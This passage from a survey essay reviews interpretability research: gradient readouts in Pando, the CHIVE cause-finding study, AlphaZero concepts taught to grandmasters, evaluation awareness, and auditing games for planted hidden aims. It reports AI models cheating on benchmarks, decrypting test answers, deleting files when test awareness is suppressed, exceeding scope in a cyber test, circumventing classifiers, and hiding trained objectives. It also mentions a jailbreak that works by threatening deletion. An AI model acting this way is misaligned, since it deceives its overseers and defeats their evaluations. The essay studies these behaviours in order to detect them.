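| Nothing, but a vote of decision trees replaces GPT-5.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

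When the models explained themselves faithfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal method. The lead of asking over relevance patching is uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. When explanations were absent or misleading, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

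The successful methods are closely related to the saliency map, which Lipton classified in 2016 as a local, post-hoc explanation. They estimate how much each input word affects the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no", then add up these estimates for each field. Relevance patching does this with modified rules for passing the signal back through the network. Both methods need white-box access, but neither describes the steps between the input and the decision.

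The last row of the table shows how much the investigator could have learned from the ten answers alone. It comes from a program that samples many decision trees, keeps those that fit the answers and predicts by a vote among them. In every condition, the program outperformed GPT-5.1 working from the same answers, and it almost matched relevance patching when explanations were misleading. The program relies on the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which a real investigator would not know. Still, some of the apparent value of gradients could come from better reasoning about the outputs.

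More answers also reduce the need for a readout. In the two conditions without faithful explanations, relevance patching led the plain investigator by about 10 points with three answers instead of ten, and the lead shrank as the number of answers grew. The investigators also could not choose their inputs, whereas a real tester could take one car and change its fields one at a time.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) automates this kind of test. The method replaces each token with close alternatives, samples many answers to each version of the prompt and measures how far the meaning of the answers shifts. It needs no gradients, but a 50-token prompt with five alternatives per token and 20 answers per version would require 5,000 answers, while a gradient requires a single backward pass through the network. Access to the internals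 can therefore greatly reduce the sampling needed to find out which inputs matter.

Gradients improved the investigator's identification of the right fields more than its prediction accuracy. Zhong and colleagues measured identification with F1, which combines the share of named fields that belong to the rule with the share of the rule's fields that the investigator named. In models without explanation training, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. Accuracy rose less because predictions also depend on exact thresholds, such as the price above which a model rejects a car. An applicant who wants to know which facts counted against them may care more about the fields than the thresholds.

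### What each readout measures

To find out why the methods differed, Zhong and colleagues analysed the importance scores that each method assigned to the fields in the car models. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in scores from relevance patching and 2 per cent for the *logit lens*, a method that translates intermediate activations into likely output words. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. Scores from sparse autoencoder features distinguished relevant from irrelevant fields no better than chance.

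This makes sense, because a model given a description of a black BMW represents the colour and the brand whether or not they affect its decision. A list of active features therefore describes the input, while a gradient estimates what the decision depends on. For the main comparison, Zhong and colleagues used gradients to choose which autoencoder features to show, but these features still carried almost no signal about the rule. The researchers suggest that autoencoder features do not divide up the gradient well. Gradients can still mislead a reader about why an input matters, as Haufe and colleagues' suppressor variables show, but *Pando* tests only which inputs matter to the model.

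The test may be somewhat unfair to the two losing methods. The researchers used ready-made autoencoders and transcoders, not trained on the fine-tuned models, and had to shorten the circuit traces to about 200,000 tokens so GPT-5.1 could read them. But they also gave an AI research agent about 25 hours to find a better way to use the available signals. It tried 78 variants, including many with autoencoder features, and improved on relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points. The planted rules are simpler than most real behaviour, and the input labels every relevant fact.

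### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and Marks, who had studied hiring bias, later worked with two colleagues on a test that uses natural behaviour. *Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, introduces CHIVE, a program that finds surprising behaviour in language models and searches for its causes. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 flags anything unexpected, then tries different edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

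In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function, randomNum, with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

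The researchers used these experiments to test three tools that read activations. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural-language autoencoder* writes a description of an activation in prose, and the third tool was an ordinary sparse autoencoder with labelled features. A predictor saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. It could call one of the tools up to five times. For 1,294 claims about Gemma, the AUC-ROC scores were:

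| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any predictor, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The tools did not help with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, either. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting each tool's prompts and settings, without improvement.

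The tools did influence the predictions, improving some and worsening others. In one case, a user asked for a small model on which to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The descriptions of Gemma's activations gave no sign that it distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, and Opus correctly became more confident that the edit would make no difference. In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, because the name was the default setting of an unrelated tool. The activation descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would have no effect.

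The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but seldom connected them. Of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the cause for three. They contained weaker clues for 47 per cent of these edits, but also for 30 per cent of edits that had no effect. Adding these clues to predictions made from the conversation alone raised the AUC-ROC by just 0.001.

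A tool that describes a model's activations may also be repeating the prompt or adding its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such tools on questions like which currency a country uses. One model processed a text that mentioned the country, and a second model answered the question from the first model's activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, the better tool averaged 64 per cent correct. Llama did equally well when the researchers showed it the text instead. When they gave the second model facts that the first lacked, it often answered from its own knowledge, so its answers did not reliably describe the first model.

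### How far the negative result extends

CHIVE's predictors could read activations but not change them. CHIVE's researchers excluded steering and activation patching because these would approximate the experiment the predictor was supposed to forecast. Interpretability researchers rely on such interventions to confirm mechanisms, so CHIVE tests three ways of reading activations, not reverse-engineering as a whole. It also omits gradients, which did best in *Pando*, and circuits. CHIVE's researchers suggest that activations may not be enough to reveal causes, and that investigators may need the weights.

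Someone could also find the causes of the behaviours in CHIVE by editing the prompt, unlike in harder cases, such as working out whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test. The same kinds of tools have helped in audits of models trained to hide a trait, where the trait can show up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause was usually in the conversation, which the predictor had already read.

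Defenders of these tools often say that they are meant to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test by other means. *Would this change your answer?* tests this defence on four cases published by the developers of the natural-language autoencoder. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the replies. Two older versions of Claude Opus read a description of each behaviour, without its cause, and proposed five possible causes. For every case and both models, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. Four cases is a small sample, and a list of guesses does not identify the right one. But researchers still need to compare any tool that suggests causes with a language model that has read only a description of the behaviour.

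The researchers also trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour. After training, the models did about as well as Opus 4.8 working from the conversation alone. But a different model trained on the same data predicted their behaviour just as accurately, so the researchers found no sign of the special self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. The two experiments are hard to compare because this one tested trained yes-or-no predictions, while Mayne and colleagues tested ordinary written explanations.

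Some information about a model is absent from its prompts and answers. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a tester discovers that a model will give bomb-making instructions if the request threatens it with deletion. The tester still doesn't know which components failed or how to repair them. Removing the threat from the prompt, as CHIVE might, would show that the threat matters but not why the safeguard fails.

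### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The best-known attempt to teach people something from a model's internals concerns AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. AlphaZero outputs only a move, so nobody can ask it for its reasons. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that its network represents many concepts human players use, although it was trained without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players lack.

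AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered. To find candidate concepts, they searched for directions in the network's activations along which the preferred continuation scored higher at every step, favouring directions that used fewer activation values.

For each candidate direction, they then looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the finished program in positions that exemplified the concept. They trained this version on some of those positions and tested it on others, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To select for novelty, they kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining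 candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
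| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn's new position weakened the opponent's king, which made a later queen sacrifice worthwhile.

The study had no control group of players who learned from other AlphaZero games. The grandmasters may have improved because the puzzles taught them to expect strange moves, or because the later puzzles were easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They did make that comparison with the artificial students, which improved more when trained on positions that exemplified a concept than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

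The grandmasters also never saw activations or concept names. They learned from positions and moves, which are outputs. The researchers used AlphaZero's internals to choose which of its many possible examples to show them.

A model's outputs can teach experts a great deal without internal readouts. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves by professional Go players and found that their play improved significantly after an AI program became publicly available. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Go players without access to such programs while serving in the Korean army did not improve significantly, but their peers with access did.

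Professional Go players seem to have learned to decide as AI does only after they could observe its reasoning. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 1.3 million professional moves, reaches this conclusion. When AlphaGo beat a human champion in 2016, players could see only its moves. An open-source program released in 2017 let them see the continuations it considered and how it rated them. The finding supports Lipton's point about the adviser, but players could see all of this on a screen without examining the network's activations.

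*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents a rival way to extract concepts that does not need activations. Its method, BinProp, has language models compare a strong move's continuation with a weaker one and look for properties that appear in only one of them, much as Schut and colleagues contrasted good and bad continuations. BinProp works for chess, Go, draughts and shogi. It nearly tripled the average score on a measure of how well the ideas carry over to new positions, compared with asking the language models to explain the move.

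A fair test would randomly assign players to study positions selected using AlphaZero's activations, BinProp or a strong chess program's disagreements with human moves. It would need far more than four players. If one group solved 47 per cent of its puzzles and another solved 40 per cent, the test would need about 780 attempts per group, or 65 players solving 12 puzzles each, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

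### Where internal readouts succeed

The successful readouts were linked to the model's choice between options. In *Pando*, gradients started from the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no". In chess, Schut and colleagues started from the difference between the plan AlphaZero chose and the plans it rejected. The tools that failed in CHIVE described whatever the model represented and seldom connected it to the behaviour being studied. A link to the choice is not enough, though, because the autoencoder features in *Pando* also had one and did not help.

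Schut and colleagues also tested each candidate before showing it to anyone, and discarded nearly all of them. CHIVE's predictors received whatever the tool produced and had to decide for themselves what to believe, which is how Opus was misled about the Twitch channel. A tool that produces many false leads could still be useful if researchers could easily remove them first.

How much an internal readout adds also depends on what the investigator already knows. A language model has read about programming errors, default settings and misleading variable names, so it can often guess why another language model made a mistake. No one could have guessed AlphaZero's unfamiliar plans this way. This fits Peng and colleagues' advice to use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. CHIVE gave its predictors a specific cause to assess, so it did not test this use.

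Lipton anticipated such discovery in 2016, noting that people sometimes train a model to predict something when they really want to explore the data. The model's predictions may then matter little in themselves, and we cannot ask for its reasons if it produces only numbers or moves. The alternatives to internal readouts are weakest here, but readouts still have to outperform simple statistics and comparisons of outputs, as the study of DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease showed.

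## Safety goals missing from the list

The five goals on Lipton's list suit a model that only takes an input and returns a prediction. Such a model can be inaccurate or biased, but its errors are accidental. The only adversaries in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* are people outside the model, such as borrowers who game their credit scores or attackers who alter an image imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it. This follows from the paper's focus on supervised learning. The classifiers of 2016 concealed nothing and did not behave differently when tested.

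Companies now use language models as agents, which choose a series of actions and operate other software. An agent may have an aim, meaning that it steers towards some outcome in many situations. It may also recognise a test, meaning that its internal activity differs between tests and real use, and that this difference affects its behaviour.

Doshi-Velez and Kim did name safety in 2017, but mainly as a problem of incomplete testing. They also discussed mismatched objectives, which are closer to the idea of an aim, but engineers wrote those objectives and can read them. They proposed checking a system's stated reasons, which works only if the stated reasons are honest.

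Treating a model as an agent adds four goals to the list: detecting aims the model does not disclose, keeping evaluations valid when the model recognises that it is being tested, providing evidence that a dangerous behaviour is absent, and obtaining a guarantee that holds for all inputs.

### Detecting undisclosed aims

An aim is undisclosed if the model pursues it without mentioning it, or denies it when asked. One bad action is weak evidence of such an aim, because confusion or a badly written instruction could also cause it. A pattern that accidents would not explain, such as errors in unrelated tasks that all favour the same outcome, is better evidence. Researchers would also have internal evidence if they found a representation of the aim and could change the whole pattern by altering that representation.

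Behaviour can reveal a model's aim only if the model acts on it while someone is watching, and even then the aim may be unclear. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a report on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately enabled internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. It could have done so because it misunderstood the limits of the exercise or because it disregarded them, so Anthropic investigated separately what the runs revealed about the model's alignment.

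Behaviour provides even less evidence about an aim that the model will not act on until some later condition is met. Barez and colleagues write that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust to *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while keeping a different aim. They add that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are enough either. Researchers can compare behavioural and mechanistic methods by auditing models in which they have planted an aim.

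### Keeping evaluations valid

A behavioural evaluation is valid if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. A model can make an evaluation invalid without intending to deceive, since recognising an ethics test may remind it of its ethical principles. Recognising a test can also distort measurements of ability. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

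To find out whether recognition matters, testers must compare a model's behaviour with and without it. They can do part of this without examining the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment with a *honeypot*, an artificial scenario that tempts a model to misbehave. In some runs, the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the other honeypots, but it did cheat on a task from a standard programming benchmark whose scoring had exploitable flaws.

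This method can increase a model's awareness that it is being tested, but testers usually need to remove that awareness. They can make a scenario more realistic, but if the model then behaves well and its output doesn't mention a test, they still cannot tell whether it recognised the test.

### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, behaved very well in safety tests, but its responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Outside testers at Apollo Research could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic tried to remove the awareness by changing the model's internal workings.

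Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing released alongside it, describes a steering experiment. The researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences between the activations for paired prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction and counted misaligned actions, such as deleting evidence.

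| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test (%) | Misaligned actions, no steering (%) | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100 | 0 | Up to a few |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In one honeypot, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a compliance scan was about to reveal this. The model could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction that represented being in a test, it deleted the files. This suggests that the model had refused partly because it was aware of the test, even though it had not said so.

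Steering along ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions in the honeypots, so the effect was not just due to disturbing the model. But the often-quoted rise from 0 to about 8 per cent is the largest effect among 14 directions, at strengths chosen to make effects visible. Most directions produced rates of 1 to 5 per cent or zero. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions combined awareness of a test with ethical behaviour, or that steering had impaired the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without discussing it, which is unusual when these models misbehave without steering.

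Anthropic concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. It also concluded that the model had really improved, because even when steered it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11 per cent of the honeypots and over 40 per cent of the sabotage scenarios. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

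To see whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers used them to predict which of 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were better than chance but weak, so the features explain only a small part of the natural variation in behaviour.

Another technique found signs of unexpressed awareness from the models' output scores alone. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers generated text with the adjusted scores

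new score + α(new score − old score)

where the new score comes from Sonnet 4.5 and the old one from an earlier model. This exaggerates whatever has changed between the two. With α = 1, the amplified model identified one scenario as a test although Sonnet 4.5 itself had not, which suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was already leaning that way. The technique cannot remove the awareness, however.

The steering experiment is one of the clearest cases in which access to a model's internals helped with a safety question, but it did not reverse-engineer anything. Anthropic states that it does not understand the mechanism behind the effect. The 8 per cent figure is also not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, since the scenarios were still artificial. To check whether steering makes a model behave as it would outside a test, researchers need models whose behaviour outside tests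 they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms that act differently in evaluations, which could provide this check.

### What later system cards report

Test awareness has continued to limit what Anthropic can conclude from its evaluations. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company says it withheld the full results of a set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 chances to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model often remarked that these were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar suppression experiment.

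In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. The effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of automated audits, and a judge score each one. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36 per cent. But cheema complains that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect of awareness on the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell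 how far to discount the good results.

### Claiming that a behaviour is absent

Before releasing a model, developers may want to claim that it does not do something dangerous, such as sabotaging research. For example, Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how it trained these models, and on its alignment tests. One limitation it lists is that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than it believes.

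Tests can support such a claim, but only up to a limit that follows from their number. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests, drawn from the same conditions as real use, without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰

The probability that the tests find no failures is 0.05 when the true failure rate, p, is about 0.0003. At any higher rate, the tests would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one failure, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. That rate would produce about 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. Testers would need about 300 million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in 100 million uses.

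Real test suites are often weaker than this because their tests are not independent. The test set that Anthropic distrusted for Haiku 4.5 consisted of many variants of three scenarios. If a model treats every variant of a scenario alike, 10,000 variants of three scenarios amount to three tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.03 to 63 per cent. If the model recognises the tests, that bound applies only to its failure rate in tests.

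Monitoring a model in real use avoids this last problem, unless the model also recognises the monitoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring within the company caught the model circumventing safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. A behaviour that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in a set of 10,000 tests.

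However, monitoring detects failures only after they happen, and it can also miss them. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception in Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the most capable it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

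A search inside a model that finds no dangerous mechanism may have missed one, so looking inside does not automatically support a stronger claim of absence. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the search finds such a mechanism when one exists. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a concealed aim, and the search never raises false alarms. Finding nothing reduces that chance to about 3 per cent if the search detects 70 per cent of such aims, but only to about 8 per cent if it detects 20 per cent.

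Researchers can measure how often a method detects aims planted in a model, but the rate may differ for aims that arise naturally. The alternative is a complete account of the model's computation, which nobody has for a large language model.

### Guarantees over all inputs

A guarantee would establish that a model never does a specified thing, whatever the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related distinction between checking a list of sensor readings that could send a self-driving car off the road and checking that the car drives safely in cities in general, without a complete list of scenarios. Testing can cover the list, but it can establish a general property only if there are few enough possible inputs to try them all. Otherwise, a guarantee requires a mathematical proof about the model's weights.

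*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, tests whether reverse-engineering a model can shorten proofs about its performance. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out the general method. Researchers turn an explanation E of the model into a *verifier*, a program V(θ, E) that also reads the model's weights θ. The verifier returns a proven lower bound on the model's accuracy over a specified range of inputs. A good verifier needs little computation and returns a bound close to the true accuracy. A wrong explanation can lead to a loose bound or a lot of computation, but not to a false bound. This is an advantage over tests such as interchange interventions, which incompatible explanations can pass.

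Gross and colleagues used transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, trained to output the largest of several numbers. If there are four numbers, each from 0 to 63, a computer can prove the model's accuracy by trying all 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ inputs, too many to try. But if researchers know that the model works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, they can check from the weights that it attends more to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that it copies each number correctly. From these checks they can calculate a bound on its accuracy, even for longer lists. This is a simplified example of how knowing a mechanism can replace a search through inputs.

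The experiments gave preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about it. Explanations that were more faithful to the model gave tighter bounds, so researchers can use the tightness of a bound to grade an explanation. However, the team could not greatly shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs.

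The main obstacle was error that no explanation accounts for. Suppose the correct answer leads by 10 points, but 20 unexplained parts of the network can each shift the result by 1 point in either direction. In practice the shifts might mostly cancel, typically adding up to about 4.5 points. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, a total shift of 20 points, so it cannot show that the answer is correct. Larger networks have many more such parts. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to accept a heuristic guarantee about the typical case instead, but this would give up the worst-case assurance that makes a proof attractive for safety.

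*Evaluating Explanations* cites further work on these proofs by Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025), and recommends the method for evaluating any causal account of a mechanism. No such proof appears to cover a language model in commercial use. Even GPT-2 small is far more complex than the models in the original experiments.

A proof also needs a precise definition of the behaviour it rules out. The largest number in a list is easy to define, but nobody has precisely defined what counts as deceiving a user. Developers could instead try to prove something narrower, such as that a model never issues a particular command, but ordinary software can already block that command without any proof about the model.

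## Audits for concealed aims, with and without access to internals

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden trait and another team tries to discover it. The first team knows what the trait is, so researchers can score a tool by how often investigators who use the tool find it.

### A model that tried to please its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first large game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the target as a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its hidden aim was to do whatever it believed would score highly with *reward models*, which developers use to grade a language model's answers during training.

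The target was first trained on text that included synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. Auditors won if they found the single aim behind these behaviors.

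*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. According to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay by researchers at FAR.AI, only the team limited to black-box access failed. The successful teams could also search the training data, so their success can't be credited to internal methods alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success at this task relied crucially on access to this data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the successful interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the data.

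Bricken, Wang and colleagues later replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, these agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the target's own data, but failed when the autoencoder's training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. That would be less useful in a real audit, where the relevant data might be extremely rare or no particular data might be responsible.

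Investigators can find many of the habits without reading activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the scores a model gives possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The tokens whose scores rose most included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that appears in one of the 52 preferences. Such a list gives an auditor good leads, but someone still has to work out what the habits have in common.

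### Reading the aim without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditor could find the aim from activations alone, using the natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the text. Training minimises the average of

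‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description earns a better score if it allows a more accurate reconstruction. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on generic text and gave it to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic reports that agents with this tool but no access to the training data found the hidden aim 12 to 15 per cent of the time. Agents without the tool did so less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate, and found that the descriptions of the target's activations mentioned "known reward model biases".

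This is good evidence that internals can reveal an aim when the training data is unavailable, but the auditors had an advantage. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on the same target had located a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but not the aim that united them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose. Agents who could search only the pretraining data gained nothing from the tool, because they often found the invented documents almost immediately. The tool helped agents who could search all the training data, because they tended to look in the later stages instead.

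Descriptions can also be wrong, because training rewards reconstruction, not truth. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a monitor model to compare true descriptions with false ones. The true description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. It won only 56 to 64 per cent of comparisons (chance is 50) with fluent versions of itself that contained one to four false claims.

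Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions more accurate by briefly rewarding true claims at the end of training. The improved tool was no better at judging whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They also found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, could identify traits such as a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. A weaker model's internals may add little when a stronger model can read the same text.

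### AuditBench

The 2025 game had only one target model, and human auditors cannot play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 target models and an automated auditor. Most of their results concern versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests.

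The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the targets on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 from scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many targets then confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. An automated attacker extracted confessions, and another model rewrote the answers without the confessions. Half the targets learned only to imitate the rewritten answers. For the other half, a method called KTO also penalised the original confessions, which made these targets confess less often.

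The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the target, and in most runs it had one other tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It audited each target 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool. The baseline auditor could also talk to the target, so the comparison largely avoids the elicitation confounder.

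Three of the black-box tools change how the auditor samples text from the target. In *prefilling*, the auditor writes the beginning of the target's reply. In *user sampling*, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. In *text completion*, the target continues raw text outside any conversation. The researchers also made a "scaffolded" version of each tool, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and returns all the results.

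The five white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. One kind of steering pushed the target model towards honesty, and the other pushed it towards the state that a confession-inducing prefill produces.

| Auditor's tools | Success over all 56 targets (%) |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2 |
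| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6 |
| Conversation only | 35.5 |
| The same three sampling tools without scaffolding | 34.5 to 35.0 |
| Results from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three scaffolded tools beat every white-box tool. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Conversation only (%) | Average with a white-box tool |
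|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 40.2 | 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation | About 34 | About 34% |
| Documents | KTO | | 3.5 points below conversation only |
| Conversations | KTO | | 3.8 points below conversation only |

Across all four groups, these figures imply that white-box tools made almost no difference on average. But that average includes honesty steering, which seriously hurt the audits because steered targets often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads. The other four tools must have averaged between 38 and 39 per cent, slightly better than conversation alone. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering performed best.

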